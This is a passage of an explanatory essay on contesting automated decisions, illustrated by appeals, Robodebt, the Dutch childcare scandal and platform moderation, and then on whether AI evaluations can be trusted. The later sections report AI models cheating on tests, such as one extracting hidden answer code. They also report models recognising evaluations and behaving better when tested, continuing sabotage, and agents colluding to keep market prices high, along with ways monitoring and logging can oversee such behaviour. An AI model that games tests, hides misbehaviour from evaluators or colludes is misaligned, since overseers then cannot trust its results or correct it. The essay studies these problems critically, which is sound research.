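An agency's reviewers often can't tell which of its decisions are wrong, but the people affected sometimes can. A man who gets a letter accusing him of hiding his wages knows whether he had a job that month. A right to contest the decision lets him dispute the accusation and makes someone reconsider it.

A successful challenge can correct the decision, compensate the person or change the system. Suppose an agency stops a tenant's housing benefit because its software misread her payslip. If she appeals, the agency may restart her payments and may also reimburse her for the resulting late fees on her rent. Neither remedy makes the software more reliable for the next tenant. To do that, the agency has to find and fix the fault that caused the misreading, and it can settle thousands of appeals without doing so.

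### What a right to contest can include

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) describes four archetypes of the right to contest, which differ along two axes. The first is how much of the procedure the law sets in advance. A "contestation rule" spells out details such as deadlines and the notice people must get, while a "contestation standard" says only that people may contest a decision and leaves the procedure to others. The second is whether the law says what makes a decision wrong. A procedural right guarantees a process, and a substantive right also gives people grounds on which they can win.

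The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets deadlines for disputing a credit card charge and lists the billing errors that count. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain automated decisions but gives little detail on how. This difference probably affects whether a challenge corrects the system or only the case. If the law lists an error, everyone affected by it can cite the list. Under a vague standard, an agency can reconsider one person's case without admitting that its method was flawed.

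Kaminski and Urban want the United States to adopt a right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation. They base this right on due process, the principle that people deserve a fair procedure when someone makes an important decision about them. On that view, the right is worth having even if it never improves the software. A Verfassungsblog post similarly describes the GDPR's rights as serving the individual's needs, such as correcting inaccurate data. It predicts that the public will learn how AI decisions work mainly through lawsuits.

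People can use a right to contest decisions only if several other conditions are met. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model with six steps: the system makes a decision, and the person learns of it, learns that they can contest it, gets an explanation, has a channel for objecting, and triggers a review. The model ends with the review and doesn't require anyone to examine the software.

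Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, go further. From 19 academic papers they draw five features that a contestable system should have:

- built-in safeguards, such as a second system that checks the decisions and flags disagreements
- controls that let staff, and sometimes the people affected, correct a decision
- explanations that also justify the decision
- a way to request human review
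- documentation and tools with which outsiders can examine the whole system

Alfrink and colleagues recommend six practices for developers. Before building anything, developers should assess what harm the system could do, then let the people it will affect argue over its design. They should test it with those people before launch, monitor it afterwards, teach users its limits and accept outside oversight. Monitoring includes using appeals as feedback on how the whole system makes decisions. Alfrink and colleagues criticise existing appeal procedures for handling each decision separately, and suggest publishing cases so that people can compare their treatment and act together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* applies the same idea to law, calling for a group right to contest AI systems that would let a community challenge a system as a whole.

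The framework is a reasonable list of ideas, but nobody has shown that it works. Many of the 19 papers aren't based on tested interventions, and *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a follow-up, acknowledges that the framework lacks validation and ready examples for practitioners.

### What 160 successful appeals leave out

Suppose an agency denies 10,000 claims and 2,000 of the denials are wrong. A tenth of the people it wrongly denied appeal, and four in five of them win. The appeals correct 160 errors and leave 1,840.

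It is realistic to assume that few people will appeal. In *Tensions in Transparent Urban AI*, researchers showed drivers in Amsterdam an electric car charging point that explained its automated decisions. Most drivers said they would simply look for another charging point if they disagreed with a decision.

Only 20% of denials are wrong, but an outsider who sees only that 80% of appeals succeed might conclude that 80% are. The success rate would be the same in a much better or much worse system. With 500 wrong denials, 50 people would appeal and 40 would win, and with 8,000, 800 would appeal and 640 would win. The rate also depends on who else appeals. If 300 people whose denials were correct had also appealed and lost, the success rate would have been 160 ÷ 500 = 32%, even though the agency's decisions were the same.

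Appeals can help correct the system if someone looks for patterns in them, which is why Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, treat contestability as a way to discover systemic errors. Suppose the agency studies its 160 reversals, traces many to misread payslips, and repairs a fault that caused 60% of all its errors. The next 10,000 similar cases then produce 800 wrong denials instead of 2,000. Appeals correct 64 of those, leaving 736 people wrongly denied instead of 1,840. The agency could also reopen the old denials that involved payslips, which would help 1,080 people who never appealed.

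Feeding appeal results into a machine-learning model could do harm, however. If the agency retrains its model on the assumption that every unappealed denial was correct, the training data will contain 1,840 wrong denials marked as correct and only 160 marked as mistakes. The agency would do better to have someone re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points.

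American courts often decide how much process a person is due by weighing its cost against its benefit, which makes investigating the software look too expensive. The legal scholar Danielle Citron points out that this test works badly for automated decisions, because figuring out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefit is spread across many wrong decisions. If the investigation costs $300,000 and each wrong denial costs someone $1,000, it isn't worth doing for one claimant, or even for the 160 who won, but it clearly is for all 2,000 who were wrongly denied.

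### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Almost all members need their insurer's approval before certain treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those.

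The appeals alone tell us very little about how many denials were wrong. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and s the share of appeals that succeed. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong denials would lie between

a × s and 1 − a × (1 − s).

Here that means between 9% and 98%. Even the lower figure may overstate bad judgment, since some requests may have lacked the necessary documents at first, as KFF notes. If an insurer denies incomplete requests and approves them once the documents arrive, a clearer form may help more than a better model.

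Differences between insurers are just as hard to interpret. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%. Centene may make more mistakes, or its appeal reviewers may be more generous.

If insurers were learning from their reversals, they should gradually stop making the kinds of denial they later reverse. The totals show no sign of this. Insurers have reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year since 2019, and they denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. But these totals combine all treatments, so an insurer could have fixed one problem while another grew. The federal agency that runs Medicare is running a pilot to collect data by type of service.

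Insurers also have little financial reason to learn from appeals. They reverse about nine of every 100 denials on appeal, and most of what they then pay is for treatment they would have had to cover anyway. They save money on any wrong denial that nobody appeals.

KFF's figures don't show which denials involved AI. The best-known claims about AI's role in denials come from a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that the company used a program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If so,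 employees had little freedom to disagree with the algorithm. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide.

The complaint also claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but this figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, which doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong.

No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that the judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court largely granted the plaintiffs' request for internal documents in March 2026. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over which defences UnitedHealth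 could raise. The plaintiffs want compensation for a whole class of members, including part of their premiums. The lawsuit has already reached further into the system than a patient's appeal could, because a patient who wins an appeal gets the treatment but no documents about the software.

### Robodebt

In Australia, appeals exposed a fault in the Robodebt scheme early and repeatedly, but the government kept using it. The scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, searched for people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on their fortnightly earnings, but the scheme took their yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If a woman earned A$26,000 between January and June, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would give her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

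Robodebt used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. Its method failed in the same way for anyone with uneven earnings, so a single well-reasoned ruling could show what was wrong with it. According to the minister Bill Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, questioned the method's legal basis in a series of rulings from 2016. One tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against it five times in 2017.

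The later Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The department could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made them public. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a judge's speech, explains that the first tier sits in private and doesn't publish its decisions. So each person who received a debt notice had to argue the case from the beginning, without knowing that others had already won.

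The official in charge of appeals hadn't read a key 2017 ruling on robodebt. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she explains that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is only about 33 decisions per person a year, so a more likely explanation is that nobody had both the job of finding the important rulings and the authority to act on them.

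A public court case led the government to change the scheme, which the tribunal's private rulings had not done. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was unlawful. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government announced that same month that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. By then the scheme had faced heavy public criticism for about three years. It was designed to cover 866,857 possible discrepancies, according to Self-Employed Australia, quoting the Royal Commission's report. The government ended the scheme in 2020, and a class action later secured refunds and A$112 million in compensation. The Australian Government has since acknowledged the Royal Commission's finding that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court did.

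The Royal Commission recommended that departments track significant tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish more of them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now urges every agency whose decisions the tribunal can review to learn from the results. These measures would make another scheme like Robodebt harder to hide, but an agency that wants the savings could still ignore what it learns.

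### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents could appeal too, but for years the courts sided with the tax authority. Parents who made small mistakes in a childcare benefit claim, or couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law required full repayment. A low success rate on appeal would have made the system look sound, although parents were losing under a rule that the court later abandoned.

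Appeals were also unlikely to expose the software. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should examine. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Parents received a demand for money but not their risk score, so they didn't know there was a score to contest. A judge could decide whether a parent owed €20,000 without asking why officials had picked that parent's file.

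People who could see many cases at once exposed the scandal. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed that the tax authority had stopped payments to many families who used the same childminding agency. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families in 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament, kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. It offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, but compensation has been slow, and some families had already lost their homes.

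### Appeals against content moderation

Social media platforms make far more automated decisions than any benefits office, so they have more appeals to learn from. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, people who disagree with a platform's decision can take it to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms, and covers its work in its *Transparency Report* (2026).

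Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it could examine the content. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content, and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases as platform errors would raise the figure to 88%, but failing to supply the content doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The 59% figure isn't the platforms' overall error rate either, because people choose which decisions to dispute.

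The Centre's decisions aren't binding, and many don't correct even the individual case. Three campaign groups received more than 1,000 decisions about posts that platforms had left up, and the Centre sided with the groups in 68% of them. The Centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. For the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply.

These disputes have revealed something about the systems. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed at all. This suggests that moderation is weak in Slovak, which a platform could test, although digiQ chose the posts and wasn't trying to measure how often the filters fail. The Act lists complying with such decisions as one way for the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, so the yearly audits it requires could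 check whether they comply. So far, the Centre has reported no measurement of whether any platform's software now makes fewer mistakes.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, provides better evidence. In 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples. Meta restored the post once the Board took up the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board ruled anyway and told Meta to improve its detection of images with text on them, since the words "breast cancer" had appeared in the picture. Meta changed the software, and the Board later reported that in one month of 2023 the change had sent human reviewers a few thousand posts that Instagram would previously have deleted automatically.

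One appeal improved an automated system, or at least stopped it from deleting some posts without a human check. It helped that the Board could choose a case for the wider problem it raised, publish its reasoning, and make a recommendation about the software, which Meta had to answer publicly. Most appeal bodies have to decide whatever cases arrive, and their job ends once they have decided them.

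### Accuracy or a feeling of fairness?

Experiments on appeals have mostly measured how people feel about them. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios asked participants to imagine that a platform had suspended their account. None of the forms of appeal they tested made participants think the decision was fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal did. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge an imaginary loan decision. Participants thought the process was fairer if the applicant could contest the result, but human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they thought it was.

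Neither experiment tested whether appeals made decisions more accurate. They probably would, at least for the people who appeal, because people are more likely to appeal when something has gone wrong. When a system is mostly right, routine review can add more errors than it removes. The benefits reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected 40% of errors and overrode 5% of correct decisions, made 1,000 routine decisions slightly worse. If half of 1,000 appealed decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would remove 200 errors and add 25. Appeal reviewers can also be biased, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing their decisions with the automated ones.

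Besides disputing the suspension, some participants in the 2020 experiment used their appeals to object to letting software make such decisions at all, and others objected to how inconsistently the platform applied its rules. A reviewer who agreed could have restored the account but would usually have had no power to change either practice.

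## Do systems improve, or only do better when tested?

When developers change a system after an audit or outside evaluation, they usually cite a test score as evidence that it improved. A higher score may mean the system does its job better, but the developer may also have adapted to the test, much as English hospitals had cleaner wards during inspections. Some AI models can also now detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

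### How a score can rise by itself

Suppose a coding model solves 300 of the 500 problems in a public test, or 60%. The developer trains a new version, and the training data happen to contain the answers to 150 of the problems. The new version solves all 150. It is also a slightly better programmer than the old one, so it solves 64% of the other 350 problems, which makes 224. Its score is

(150 + 224) ÷ 500 = 74.8%.

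The old version would solve 60% of fresh problems of the same difficulty and the new one 64%, so the model's ability went up by only 4 points while its public score went up by almost 15. This can happen without anyone cheating, because public problems and their answers easily end up in the large collections of text that developers use for training.

A fresh test shows the difference only if it has enough problems. If each version got its own 500 fresh problems, luck alone could produce a gap of up to about 6 points. The developer would need more than 1,000 problems per version to be fairly confident that a gain of 4 points was real.

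### Publishing only the best score

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that users of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, type their own prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. There is therefore no fixed set of questions to memorise.

But companies found another way to score higher. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

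This inflates scores because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,300, and luck typically moves each result by about 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 1,315 on average, while a rival that enters an equally good model once will average 1,300. Real versions also differ from each other, which raises the best score further. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found in a simulation that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes instead of 50%. The researchers also entered private versions in the real Arena, where even a few brought large gains.

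Some of that gain may be real, since a company that picks the highest scorer from ten versions will tend to pick one that voters like. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and topics popular on the Arena, so they may do less well elsewhere. If companies published the score of every version they entered, readers could at least allow for the role of luck in the highest score.

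### Coding tests that models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model gets the report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and the industry widely used it to measure progress. OpenAI abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

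One reason was that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that one of its models couldn't reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, accepted a repair only if it used a function name that the problem never mentioned.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's ID alone.

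Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two effects don't cancel out, because a model that has seen the original repair can use the required function name, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it fails. If the problems outside the audit were sound, a model that hadn't seen the repairs would be unlikely to score much above 84% ((500 − 82) ÷ 500). The best published score was already 80.9%. Nobody can correct that score for memorisation, because OpenAI didn't measure how many points memorisation added. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

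OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

Judging by these numbers, models probably did get better at programming, but by less than the scores suggest. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed between 56 and 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks accept incomplete repairs, which would explain some of those passes. But even the higher count of broken tasks is only 34% of the test, so at least 23 of the 57 points gained must have come from tasks that the engineers hadn't marked as broken.

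Even those 23 points may not all reflect skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. A programmer who audited the whole test found that 15% to 24% of its cases were unsolvable, and says in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* that its maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem.

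### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Models can also cheat during a test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

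Cheating made it almost impossible for METR to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different results, depending on how it counted these attempts:

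| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% if the tester excludes those six tasks.

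None of these methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task fairly, which may be wrong. Counting it as success gives the model credit for programming when it found the answer instead. Leaving those attempts out avoids both assumptions, but left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks.

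The choice also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a figure of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures.

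METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may have improved or only become better at avoiding detection. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning.

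### Models that recognise tests

A model can follow every rule of a safety test and still make the result misleading, if it behaves well only because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in 0.4% of them (20% × 2%). If the next version recognises 95%, they will see 0.1%. The new version will look four times as safe, though both misbehave equally often in real cases. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because it would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

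Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the measure used for Epic's sepsis model, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

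Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model judges whether it is being tested without being asked, or acts on that judgment. The real sessions came from public collections, which may differ from a company's ordinary traffic. The results also depend on which model wrote the sessions. In one comparison, all the models judged sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use.

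Other researchers count how often a model mentions being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues report that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17% in tests by Neo Research. But *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it tested almost never mentioned being tested. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these counts are likely to underestimate how often models do.

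Showing that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is harder. The most worrying evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic weakened some of the model's internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more, which brought its results closer to those of the older Sonnet 4. Some of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 may therefore have come from recognising tests, though weakening the features could also have affected the model in other ways.

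Results for other models are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing models' awareness of being tested had effects that differed in size and even direction between models, and another in which adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more requests when they said they were being tested. This is only a correlation, because a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and be something any careful model would refuse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which examined six openly available models, concludes that no single measure captures the problem.

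Good results on safety tests therefore deserve less confidence than they seem to, but nobody knows how much less. In AISI's tests, no model tried to sabotage AI safety research unprompted. When AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Opus 4.7 may be safer than Opus 4.6, or it may have been better at recognizing the test. AISI names evaluation awareness as a limit on these tests, and METR raised the same concern about Opus 4.6 in March. Bad results aren't completely reliable either, since a model might misbehave only because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

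### AI agents in a market with penalties

Researchers can put AI agents under supervision and measure what they do, instead of trying to find out how a model would behave without supervision. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues did this in a simulated market in *Institutional AI* (2026). Two AI agents each ran a firm and repeatedly decided how much of two products to make. The price of a product fell as the firms made more of it, so they could keep prices up by dividing the market, each mostly making a different product.

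The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each:

- In the first, there were no rules against collusion.
- In the second, the agents' instructions included a written ban on collusion, but nobody enforced it.
- In the third, software watched the market and could issue warnings, fine firms between 35% and 100% of a round's profits, or suspend them.

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement. The difference between no rules and the written ban could easily be due to chance, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models tested.

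Penalties work here for much the same reason that the threat of exposure can make a developer fix a fault, but the threat of a penalty often wasn't enough on its own. The software had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

The main weakness is that the software detected collusion using the same two measures the researchers used to judge the result, which were how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The agents may have competed more, or they may have learned to keep those measures low. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves reduced profits, so the fall doesn't show which happened. Prices would have been a better independent check. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

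The experiment is also much simpler than a real market, which has more than two firms, as well as contracts, new competitors and private conversations. The researchers chose the penalties after trial runs in the same kind of market, so the penalties may work less well in a different one. The models themselves didn't improve. The same models colluded when nobody enforced the rules, so a company would have to keep enforcing them for as long as it used the agents.

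### Tests that are harder to game

Test makers usually deal with leaked questions by keeping the questions secret. OpenAI recommends tests like GDPVal, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Expert writing and grading cost more than automatic scoring. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults like the ones in the coding tests, and a developer who can run a secret test many times can still publish only the best score.

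Testers can also replace the questions regularly, so leaked answers soon become useless. But a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so testers still need to run a model's old and new versions on the same questions.

Neither method stops a model from recognising a test, because a model can do that without having seen the questions before. AISI has built a tool that makes its tests look more like real use. Other researchers take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have a new model write a replacement. But Li and colleagues found that these conversations still carry traces of the original model.

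Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access so they can look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't mention, and repeat tests with that awareness reduced. They would need to check the effect carefully, because *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* warns that a model may mention tests less often overall while the kind of awareness that matters for safety stays the same.

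Checking real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. According to METR, OpenAI's extensive monitoring of how its own staff used its models revealed relevant incidents. But serious failures may be too rare to find in a small sample. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Reviewers may also miss failures because real tasks have no answer key.

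Data from real use is therefore most helpful for checking the tests. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of safety tests but in 2% of a random sample of similar real sessions, it is less safe than the tests suggest, even if no one can explain the difference.

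## Can systems be designed so that outsiders can check them?

To compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, an auditor needs records of what it did and a way to confirm that the same model was running both times. Many developers provide neither. New York's hiring audits generally don't include version numbers, and METR and Redwood haven't verified that OpenAI patched the flaws they found in its monitoring.

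Governance by design means building the means of oversight into a system's technical structure, so that auditors don't have to piece everything together afterwards. An auditor needs to:

- know which system ran
- reconstruct what it did
- test it under realistic conditions
- confirm that a repair has reached the people who use it

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish a system's auditability from its transparency. A hiring tool could be impossible to audit even if the vendor published all its code, because the vendor might have kept no record of which version scored which applicant. A tool with secret code can be auditable if the vendor keeps good records and lets an auditor see them. According to Verma and colleagues, many AI developers treat such records as optional, partly because they work on several fast-moving projects at once. The EU's AI Act will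 require high-risk systems to have logs and technical documentation.

### Accountable algorithms

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) wanted people to be able to check an automated decision even when the program behind it is secret. Their basic requirement is procedural regularity, which means the decision maker fixes the rules in advance and applies them consistently.

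One of their examples is the US green-card lottery, in which a computer picks winners from millions of applicants. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error meant that about 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days of the month-long entry period.

Their method starts with a cryptographic commitment. Before the draw, the department publishes a number calculated from its program and from the random "seed" that determines the winners. The number reveals neither, but if the department later changes either one, the number no longer matches. After the draw, the department gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the program, that the program it committed to produced that applicant's result. Someone outside the department should supply part of the seed, because otherwise an official could try different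 seeds until a friend won.

An agency can commit to a secret by publishing a number calculated from it, but outsiders can work out the secret if it has few possible values. If the secret is a whole-number cut-off score between 0 and 100, anyone can calculate the number for all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The agency prevents this by combining the secret with a long random number before it does the calculation.

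A proof of this kind wouldn't have prevented the 2011 error by itself, because the faulty program ran exactly as written and would have passed. The blog post *accountable algorithms* (2016), which summarises the work, therefore suggests that policymakers think in terms of invariants, which are facts about a system that hold for any input. For the lottery, a useful invariant would be that the date of an application never affects its chance of winning.

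Invariants work best for rules that someone can state exactly. A vendor might prove that its hiring tool never reads the box where applicants give their sex, but a trained model can often infer sex from the rest of the application. And nobody can state exactly what it means for a tool to pick people who will be good at the job.

### Records from the start of development

Raji and colleagues begin earlier, with the records developers keep while building a system. Their internal audit has five stages. Auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm (scoping), find out who built which part and how it might fail (mapping), gather the documents (artifact collection), test the system, and weigh the results before anyone decides whether to launch (reflection).

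For the mapping stage, Raji and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. In a common version, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. For the hiring tool, rejecting qualified people with career breaks might get 7 × 8 × 9 = 504, while a crash that everyone notices might get 3 × 5 × 1 = 15. The scores are only opinions, but scoring makes the team consider failures that are hard to notice as well as obvious ones. Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the method for ethical risks in AI products.

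In an example audit, a photo booth takes a picture when it detects a smile. Mapping shows that this seemingly harmless product could exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where photographs are more formal. The documents show that only 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 45, so the auditors know to test the booth on older customers before the launch.

An outside auditor could later use the same documents. However, both of the audit's examples, the photo booth and a tool for screening child abuse reports, are imaginary, so they show how the framework would operate but not how many faults it finds. Verma and colleagues add that companies rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders.

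### Verifiable claims, logs and identifiers

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors asked how AI companies could make claims that other people can check. For example, "No employee can read a stored chat without leaving an entry in a log that our auditor holds" is much easier to check than "We take privacy seriously." They recommended outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, shared records of incidents, audit trails, and security features for AI chips. These recommendations were mostly a research agenda, but companies have since implemented some of them.

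Logs are the most common feature of systems designed for outside checks. A developer can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by including in each entry a code calculated from the previous one. If someone deletes entry 500 out of 1,000, the codes stop matching from that point on. The developer could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later codes, but not if it sends the latest code to an outsider every night. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, take a simpler approach. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend keeping records of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite.

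Neither method helps with events that were never logged, and a log that only the developer can read isn't much use to an outsider.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving individual running copies of an AI system identifiers that connect their actions to the system and to whoever is responsible. A website dealing with an agent could then look up which model it uses and whom to contact if it causes trouble. An agent breaking the rules has little reason to show its identifier, so this would work only if websites turned away agents without one.

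OpenAI already uses identifiers internally. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company announced in November. Each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before producing any output for that job. If someone cancels the ID, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs stop.

### Checking a model by its fingerprint

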